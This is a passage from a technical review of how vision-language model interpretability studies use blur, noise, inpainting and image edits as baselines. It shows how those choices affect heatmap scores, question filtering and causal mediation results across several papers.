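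That increase shows that the search worked, since the search and the insertion score measure nearly the same quantity, but it is weak evidence that the regions explain the model's behaviour on the unedited photograph. A stronger check would use a replacement that the search did not use. Gu and colleagues also used the masks to correct wrong answers, with success rates of 94.44% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 96.00% for LLaVA-1.5. Searching for the edit with the desired effect is reasonable for that purpose.

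Blur may also affect comparisons between vision-language models. Xing and colleagues found that vision encoder design significantly affected where models focus (p = 0.0008), while language model size did not (p = 0.121). LLaVA-1.5 and Mini-Gemini, for example, use the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but their insertion scores on MMVP were 0.811 and 0.669. Blur mainly removes fine detail, and Mini-Gemini is designed to use more of that detail, so some of the difference could come from the blurred baseline. Repeating the comparison with noise and blank images would test this.

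### The baseline also selects the questions

Before drawing heatmaps, Xing and colleagues checked how much each answer depended on the image, using the blurred copy as the version without visual information. For LLaVA-1.5, blurring lowered the probability of the answer by less than 30% on 25.3% of MMVP questions, 7.5% of MMStar and 8.9% of CV-Bench. For Cambrian, the shares were 3.3%, 4.2% and 1.1%.

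The researchers kept only the questions for which every model had a clear difference in probability. This left roughly 105 questions from MMVP (35%), 705 from MMStar (47%) and 900 from CV-Bench (34%). The paper gives no exact cut-off. Judging by the share of MMStar questions that each model would exclude, a rule requiring every model's probability to fall by at least 70% would have kept at least 62.5% of them. The actual rule must have been stricter, or removing the answer options must have changed the probabilities.

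A small drop may mean that the model ignored the picture and guessed from the question, or that the blurred picture still contained the answer. For example, if the question is "What colour is the dog?", a blurred brown dog is still a brown patch, so the probability of "brown" might fall only from 0.90 to 0.80, giving a log-likelihood ratio of 0.12. On a blank image it might fall to 0.30, giving 1.10. A study that used blur would probably exclude the question, while one that used a blank image would keep it.

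Filtering with blur therefore favours questions about fine detail over those about colour, layout or the general scene. The heatmaps for the remaining questions may look more concentrated than usual, because a detail usually occupies a small area. A noisy baseline could instead let through questions that the model can answer from language alone, because if the noise leads the model to describe static or to refuse, nearly every answer becomes unlikely.

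The baseline also determines which words of an answer count. With blur, "brown" might fall below the threshold even in a question that passed the filter because of another word, and the heatmap would then leave out the evidence for the colour. Changing from blur to a blank image can therefore change the questions, the words, the optimisation and the scoring at once. To isolate the effect on the heatmap, researchers would first have to choose one set of questions and words to use with every baseline, preferably keeping only questions that depend on the image under all of them.

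### Scoring protocols since 2025

Several newer methods draw a heatmap from the model's internal activity and edit pixels only to score the heatmap. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines attention weights with gradients. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each visual token contributes directly to the scores of the output words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows contributions from the image through the model's written reasoning to its answer. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reads each visual token's state as a prediction of the target word, at several image sizes, and combines the results.

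These maps avoid the strongest form of circular scoring because they aren't made by searching for pixels that score well on the test. Their scores still depend on the replacement pixels, and the protocols also differ in other ways.

| Study | Insertion starts from | What the score measures | Share of the image edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Blurred image | Area, for selected words of the answer | Up to 100% |
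| Shen | Blurred image | Area, for the whole response | Up to 5%, 15% or 30% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Blurred image | Area, for the whole reasoning and answer | Up to 100%, in 20 steps |
| Gong and colleagues | Blank canvas | One point on the curve, for the response | At 5%, 15% and 30% |
| Liang and colleagues | Baseline image | Change in the log-probability of one object word | At 10%, 20% and 30% |

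Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. On MMStar, the optimised heatmaps for LLaVA-1.5 had an insertion score of 0.953, while those of Yuan and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.600 when only image regions were edited. Both studies blurred pixels, but the first used the filtered 47% of the questions and scored only the words that depend on the image. The second scored every token of the reasoning, including many that follow from earlier text. The difference in scores therefore does not show which method or model is better.

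Yuan and colleagues also force each curve to move in one direction. Suppose $r$ is 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 as regions disappear in equal steps. The protocol replaces the 0.8 with 0.5 because a deletion curve may not rise, and this lowers the area from 0.525 to 0.45. Every curve that changes direction therefore scores better than it would without this rule. The correction also hides cases where removing a distracting region makes the original response more likely.

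To rank image and text tokens together, the same study measures how much the response degrades when padding embeddings replace all the tokens of the image, the text or both, then rescales the image scores accordingly. The scoring also uses padding for the question, but it uses blurred pixels for the image. The rescaling cannot affect the image-only scores, because it preserves the order of the image tokens. In the joint ranking, it raised the average insertion score from 0.602 to 0.610.

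The area under a curve and a single point on it are also different quantities. GLIMPSE's deletion score of 0.617 is the average height of its curve over the first 30% of the image, while the 50.34% for Saliency-R1's method on COCO captions is the height of its curve at the 30% mark. If a curve fell in a straight line from 1 and averaged 0.617, it would end at about 0.23. Comparing the two published figures directly would wrongly suggest that the Saliency-R1 curve had fallen further.

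A blank canvas makes the first steps of the insertion test almost uninformative. Gong and colleagues tested seven methods on COCO captions, and all of them scored between −0.12% and 0.06% with 5% of the pixels restored. On OpenPSG, every method scored below zero, meaning the response was less likely with the restored pixels than with a blank canvas. Shen used a blurred background and reported 0.134 for GLIMPSE at 5%, although with a much larger model and different questions.

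Even the order of methods can change between studies. Both Shen and Gong and colleagues tested raw attention, Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. Lower deletion scores are better, and higher insertion scores are better:

| Method, 30% of the image | Shen, deletion | Shen, insertion | Gong and colleagues, deletion | Gong and colleagues, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
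| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 | 73.50% | 15.95% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 | 78.34% | 28.02% |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 | 58.48% | 38.43% |

Attention rollout was the worst of the three methods in Shen's tests but the best in Gong and colleagues' results on COCO captions. The background may have contributed to this difference, but the studies also used different tasks and different sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 and 3 billion parameters. Each study tested all three methods in the same way, so its ranking is valid for that setting, but the rankings do not support a general claim about which method is most faithful.

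Liang and colleagues keep the edits small because, they argue, small edits measure the effect of the top-ranked regions before large masks, unnatural baseline images or saturation of the score dominate the result. The same reasoning applies to other ablations. In Qwen2-VL-2B, replacing the top 10% of pixels lowered the log-probability of an object word by 1.205, reducing its probability to about 30% of the original. Replacing 30% lowered the log-probability by 2.403, reducing the probability to about 9% of the original.

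A 10% budget is still large for a small object. The dog in the earlier examples fills 2.8% of its picture, so the budget is more than three times the dog's area. A method that highlights the whole dog and some grass could score almost the same as one that marks the dog exactly. For small objects, budgets of 1%, 2% and 3% would separate these methods better.

Liang and colleagues do not rescale their results, so comparisons across models are also unreliable. At 30%, their insertion gain was 2.825 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 5.659 in InternVL3-2B. The gain may be larger in InternVL3-2B simply because that model assigned the word a much lower probability on the baseline image, which left more to regain.

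### Do the maps agree?

Xing and colleagues compared the scores of maps made with blur, noise and blank images, but not the maps themselves. Different maps can have similar scores. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, a map made with blur could highlight the left one and a map made with noise the right one. Restoring either dog could bring back the answer "Yes" equally fast, so the two maps would have similar insertion scores.

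The study by Jain and colleagues is still a useful example of how to measure agreement between heatmaps, although it covers only classifiers. For LLaVA-1.5, researchers could average each heatmap within each of the 576 patches and compare the top 58 patches (10%). Two maps that share half of these patches have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, while two random selections would have about 0.05. A rank correlation over all patches would complement this, although it gives much weight to the order of patches that hardly matter.

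Both measures need controls. The optimisation can produce different maps on different runs, so researchers should also compare repeated runs with the same baseline. If two maps made with blur have a similarity of 0.50, a similarity of 0.45 between a blur map and a noise map would show that the replacement has little effect. Comparing maps for unrelated images provides a lower reference point, since smooth maps concentrated near the centre of the picture overlap more than random patches do.

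Heatmaps can differ widely in their correlation with human attention for reasons unrelated to pixel replacement. Xing and colleagues reported a rank correlation of about −0.20 between their maps and those of people answering the same questions, for both LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. Shen reported +0.25 for GLIMPSE with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and suggested that the negative result came from an optimisation that favours small, scattered regions. The two studies used different models and possibly different subsets of the questions, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

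Shen also reports a cleaner comparison that uses the same model, images and questions. An existing method that combines gradients and attention had a correlation of −0.153 with human attention when it used all the layers and +0.171 when it used only the last twelve. The method uses no replacement pixels, so heatmaps can differ this much for other reasons. Researchers therefore have to keep every other part of a method fixed to attribute a difference between two heatmaps to blur or noise.

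## Experiments with inpainted and edited images

The blurred, blank and noisy patches in heatmap studies are visibly artificial. Inpainting instead fills the removed region with pixels that fit the rest of the picture, such as plain grass where a dog was lying. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used LaMa, a convolutional network that extends the surrounding background into the gap. Other researchers use diffusion models, which generate pictures from noise step by step and can follow a written description of the new content.

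The vision encoder processes the edited image like any other. LLaVA-1.5 still produces 576 visual tokens with their usual position IDs, and if the edit is convincing, the tokens' lengths and directions should be typical of real images. As with any pixel edit, the object's original pixels never reach the encoder, so it cannot spread information from them to neighbouring tokens.

### An absent object or an unknown region

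LaMa repaints only the area inside the mask, so evidence of a removed dog can remain outside it, such as a shadow, a reflection in a puddle or a lead that ends in mid-air. The repainted area may also contain smears or repeated textures that the encoder turns into unusual features.

Even a perfect edit that removes the dog shows only how the model would respond if the dog were absent. This can differ greatly from how it would respond if that part of the picture were unknown. Suppose a dog's lead runs into the masked area, and 80% of photographs with these surroundings have a dog there. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 when there is a dog and 0.05 when there is only grass. Replacing the dog with grass therefore gives the region an importance score of $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.05$, or 2.89.

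Researchers would instead treat the region as unknown by painting many versions that fit the surroundings, and 80% of these versions would contain a dog. The average probability of "Yes" would be $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$, and the score would be only 0.21. An object-removal tool cannot estimate this second score because it is designed to paint background.

Cruder replacements do not reliably represent an unknown region either. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third possible answer to 300 questions from POPE. Given a completely black image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "No" to every question. When they mixed the photograph with 75% noise, it chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown" in either condition.

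### Filtering out objects that models guess from context

A model may report a keyboard because it detects a monitor. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used inpainting to exclude such cases before replacing any tokens. They started with 6,403 objects in 3,560 COCO photographs. Each object filled between 0.4% and 60% of its image and was the only one of its category there. They erased each object from its photograph with LaMa and kept in the dataset only the 2,248 objects (35%) that all three models identified in the original photograph and missed in the inpainted one.

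This selection affects the size of the later results. If a model could guess 40 of 100 objects from context, removing all visual evidence of the objects would change at most 60 answers. With those 40 excluded, the removal could change every remaining answer. The drops in classification after mean replacement apply to objects chosen for being hard to guess, so they would probably be smaller in an unfiltered set of photographs.

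LLaVA-1.5-7B's starting classification score of 58.1% is puzzling. If the filter had used the main experiment's prompt and scoring, LLaVA would have named every remaining object correctly before the ablation. The yes/no prompt does not fit well either, because one of the models answered "Yes" for 70% of the removed objects. If that rate covers the full set, at most 1,921 of the 6,403 objects could have passed. Whichever prompt the researchers used, passing the filter did not guarantee that LLaVA could name the object in the main task.

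Neo and colleagues' filter covered the objects with noise instead of inpainting them. The two filters can give different results for the same photograph. For example, if a keyboard in front of a monitor is covered with noise, the model may still predict a keyboard, so the noise filter rejects the photograph. If LaMa paints an empty desk there, the edited image is evidence that there is no keyboard, so the inpainting filter keeps the photograph.

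When average vectors later replace the keyboard's tokens, the model no longer has evidence of an empty desk and may go back to guessing. The inpainting filter can therefore keep objects that the model can still name after token replacement, which would make their tokens appear less important. The noise filter matches mean replacement more closely, since both hide the object without showing what is behind it. But noise may also disrupt the model so much that it misses an object it could otherwise have inferred, and the filter would then keep that object.

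Shadows cause the opposite error in the inpainting filter. If a model identifies a dog from the shadow that LaMa left behind, the filter rejects the photograph even though the model used visual evidence.

Replacing the object's tokens impaired LLaVA-1.5's object naming more in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment than in Neo and colleagues'. The filters cannot explain this difference on their own, because the studies also used different object sizes, masks and prompts. Running both filters on the same photographs would show how often they disagree.

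### Inpainted images in causal mediation analysis

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also used inpainting to find the attention heads that carry information about an object. For 50 images, they compared three runs of the model. The source run used the original photograph, and the base run used the version with the object removed. The patched run repeated the base run with one head's activations at the prompt tokens copied from the source run. The paper names LaMa as its inpainting tool but describes the inpainting model in this experiment as diffusion-based, so it is unclear which one produced these images.

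The score for each head is its mediation fraction,

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}},$$

where each $P$ is the perplexity of the answer in that run. A value of 1 means that copying this head alone restores the original performance, and 0 means that it makes no difference. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.90 in the source run, 0.30 in the base run and 0.36 in the patched run. The perplexities are 1.11, 3.33 and 2.78, so the mediation fraction is 0.25.

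In the LLaVA models, most heads with a clear effect were in layers 11 to 16, for both drawing boxes and recognising objects. In InternVL-3.5, they were in layers 16 to 22. Nearly all heads outside these ranges scored close to zero. The pattern agrees with the attention-blocking experiments on the same models, which inserted no new content, so inpainting alone is unlikely to have produced it.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks depend on largely different heads. The tasks shared only two of their top ten heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL-3.5. However, they shared 20 of their top 50 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 2.4. Setting the outputs of the most important recognition heads to zero also made the boxes much less accurate, which suggests that drawing a box depends partly on recognising the object.

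Many heads, especially in InternVL-3.5, had negative mediation fractions, meaning that copying their activations made the answer less likely than it was without the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that these heads may carry evidence against the answer, or contextual signals that conflict with it.

To test whether such heads are harmful, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to the What's Up photographs, with up to 50 image pairs per model, and then set the negative heads' outputs to zero during normal runs. Accuracy declined gradually rather than consistently improving, and the size of the decline depended on the model. They conclude that a negative value reflects a conflict between the copied activations and the rest of the base run. For example, a head may carry information about a mug into a run where every other head has processed an empty table.

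Liu and colleagues replaced perplexity in the formula with the average negative log-likelihood per token. In the example above, this changes the mediation fraction from 0.25 to 0.17, so values from the two studies are not directly comparable. The layers with the strongest effects are more comparable. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they were again around layers 11 to 16, while the heads for spatial relations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were mostly in layers 16 to 20.

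The mediation fraction is unreliable when removing the object barely changes the answer. This can easily happen with the yes/no questions that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used for recognition, since models tend to answer "Yes" to them anyway. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.90 in the source run and 0.85 in the base run, a rise to 0.87 in the patched run gives a mediation fraction of 0.41. For spatial relations, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which removing the object made the answer worse, but these can still include pairs with a small decline.

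### Noise in early causal tracing

Researchers used noise in these experiments before they used edited images. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. BLIP's question encoder attends to the image, and a decoder then produces the answer. They chose 200 questions about colours because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly, compared with 26% of questions about locations.

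For each image, they drew one sample of noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and multiplied all 577 image vectors by it. They then restored one activation at a time from the clean run and calculated the share of the lost probability that came back:

$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

With the probabilities from the earlier example, this gives 0.10, so even the same change in an answer can produce three different recovery scores.

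Only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had a large effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might not use the image until its final layers, or that the final layers might override activations restored in earlier ones. The second explanation is plausible because BLIP's question encoder attends to the image repeatedly. Restoring an activation in layer 3, for example, doesn't stop later layers from taking in the corrupted image.

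The noise also did not remove the image's content. Every vector was multiplied by the same sample, so differences between patches survived in distorted form. If the sample was a single number, the vectors either all kept their direction or, with a 42% chance, all reversed it. In Li and Janson's terms, multiplying by this noise is a partial ablation, but the result would be very different from the image inputs the question encoder normally receives.

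### Semantic image pairs

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* replaced noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property. In one pair, the first photograph shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat. The model chooses between "puppy" and "goat", and the researchers copy activations from the puppy run into the goat run. Other pairs differ in an object's state, such as whether a building is modern or ancient, or in a person's facial expression.

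The image-pair and noise experiments used the same model and questions, so the corruption method must explain why image pairs pointed to BLIP's middle feed-forward layers and noise only to the last ones. The researchers argue that the image pairs are more reliable, partly because replacing words in the question also pointed to the early and middle layers, but this agreement does not prove the noise result wrong.

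Image pairs and noise also measure different things. A component that detects "an animal lying on grass" behaves similarly in the puppy and goat runs, so copying its activations from one run to the other changes little. Noise would disturb it and could make it appear important. Image pairs are better for finding what distinguishes a puppy from a goat, but they can miss components that both answers require.

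The pairs are separate photographs, so the animals' poses and backgrounds may differ too. The researchers therefore also used Stable Diffusion to repaint one part of a photograph, for example to put a man on a chair instead of on sand. The layers that appeared important were very similar to those found with the photograph pairs. Some edits introduced errors, such as extra fingers on a hand.

### Editing one concept at a time

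In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tried to limit each edit to the part of the picture that the question is about. GPT-4o rewrote a question such as "Is the shirt blue?" to ask about a different colour. A segmentation tool marked the shirt, and a diffusion model called PowerPaint changed it. The researchers inspected the pictures and rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or altered something else. They used 12,647 questions about objects, attributes and relations.

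The experiment included only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and differently afterwards. The new answer is usually right for the edited picture. For example, if a black shirt becomes blue, the answer to "Is the shirt blue?" should change from "No" to "Yes". The filter therefore selects edits that the model detected, and the results may not apply to changes that it missed.

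Copying activations from the original run again had the largest effects in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the last token of the prompt, the effect was largest in layer 16 for attention and layer 18 for the feed-forward part. Information about objects became important earlier (layers 5 to 10) than information about attributes and relations (layers 9 to 15). In InstructBLIP, the feed-forward effect at the last token was largest in layer 23, so the middle layers do not have the largest effect in every model.

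Wang and colleagues did not repeat this analysis with noise. Instead, they compared the methods by the similarity between the CLIP features of the edited and original pictures. For colour questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 with their edits and 0.60 with masking. It fell from 0.88 to 0.34 as Gaussian noise increased. The edits therefore disturbed the image less than strong noise did. But high similarity alone does not make a good ablation, since an edit that changed nothing would have a similarity of 1. A fairer test would compare edits and noise that change the same number of answers.

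Studies that use meaningful edits can still identify different attention heads as important. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* lists about 20 important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Wang and colleagues list 50 across their seven types of question. The lists share no heads, although about one match would be expected by chance. This may be mainly because the studies scored heads differently. Wang and colleagues ran the original pictures and replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They did not use their edited pictures in this step, so the mismatch does not show that the edits gave conflicting results.

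### Swapping the object in the question

Lan and colleagues used Gemini 3 to edit pictures, replacing the object named in the question with an unrelated one. For the question "Is there a dog?", the edited picture might show a suitcase in the dog's place, making the correct answer "No". They began with 149 POPE questions whose answer was "Yes" and ended with 117 usable pictures, after excluding those where the object was hard to isolate or the edit failed.

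They also tried painting the object's exact outline black and covering the whole rectangle around it. The table shows how often the models still answered "Yes", in per cent.

| Model | Original | Black outline | Black rectangle | Swapped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
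| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Lan and colleagues take the high rates of "Yes" with a black outline as evidence that the rest of the scene is enough to sustain the answer, but a black, dog-shaped area still shows the shape of a dog. The rectangle hides the shape but still reveals that something is missing. The swap shows something else in the object's place, and every model answered "Yes" least often in that condition. They still did so 27% to 63% of the time, which is stronger evidence that models rely on context or tend to answer "Yes", although the edits may have left some traces of the original object.

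The choice of edit changes which model seems to depend most on the object. With the black rectangle, Qwen3-VL-8B still answers "Yes" 84% of the time, so it appears to depend on the object least. After the swap, it answers "Yes" 34% of the time, which is among the lowest rates, compared with 63% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 117 pictures, each swap percentage is uncertain by about 9 points, so the gap between these two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three Qwen3-VL models are too close to rank.

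The six models rank differently when noise covers the whole image. When Lan and colleagues mixed the images with 75% noise, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest accuracy, at 72%, and Gemma-3-12B had the lowest, at 54%. Inferring objects from the general scene could help a model when noise obscures the details, but mislead it when an edit has replaced the object.
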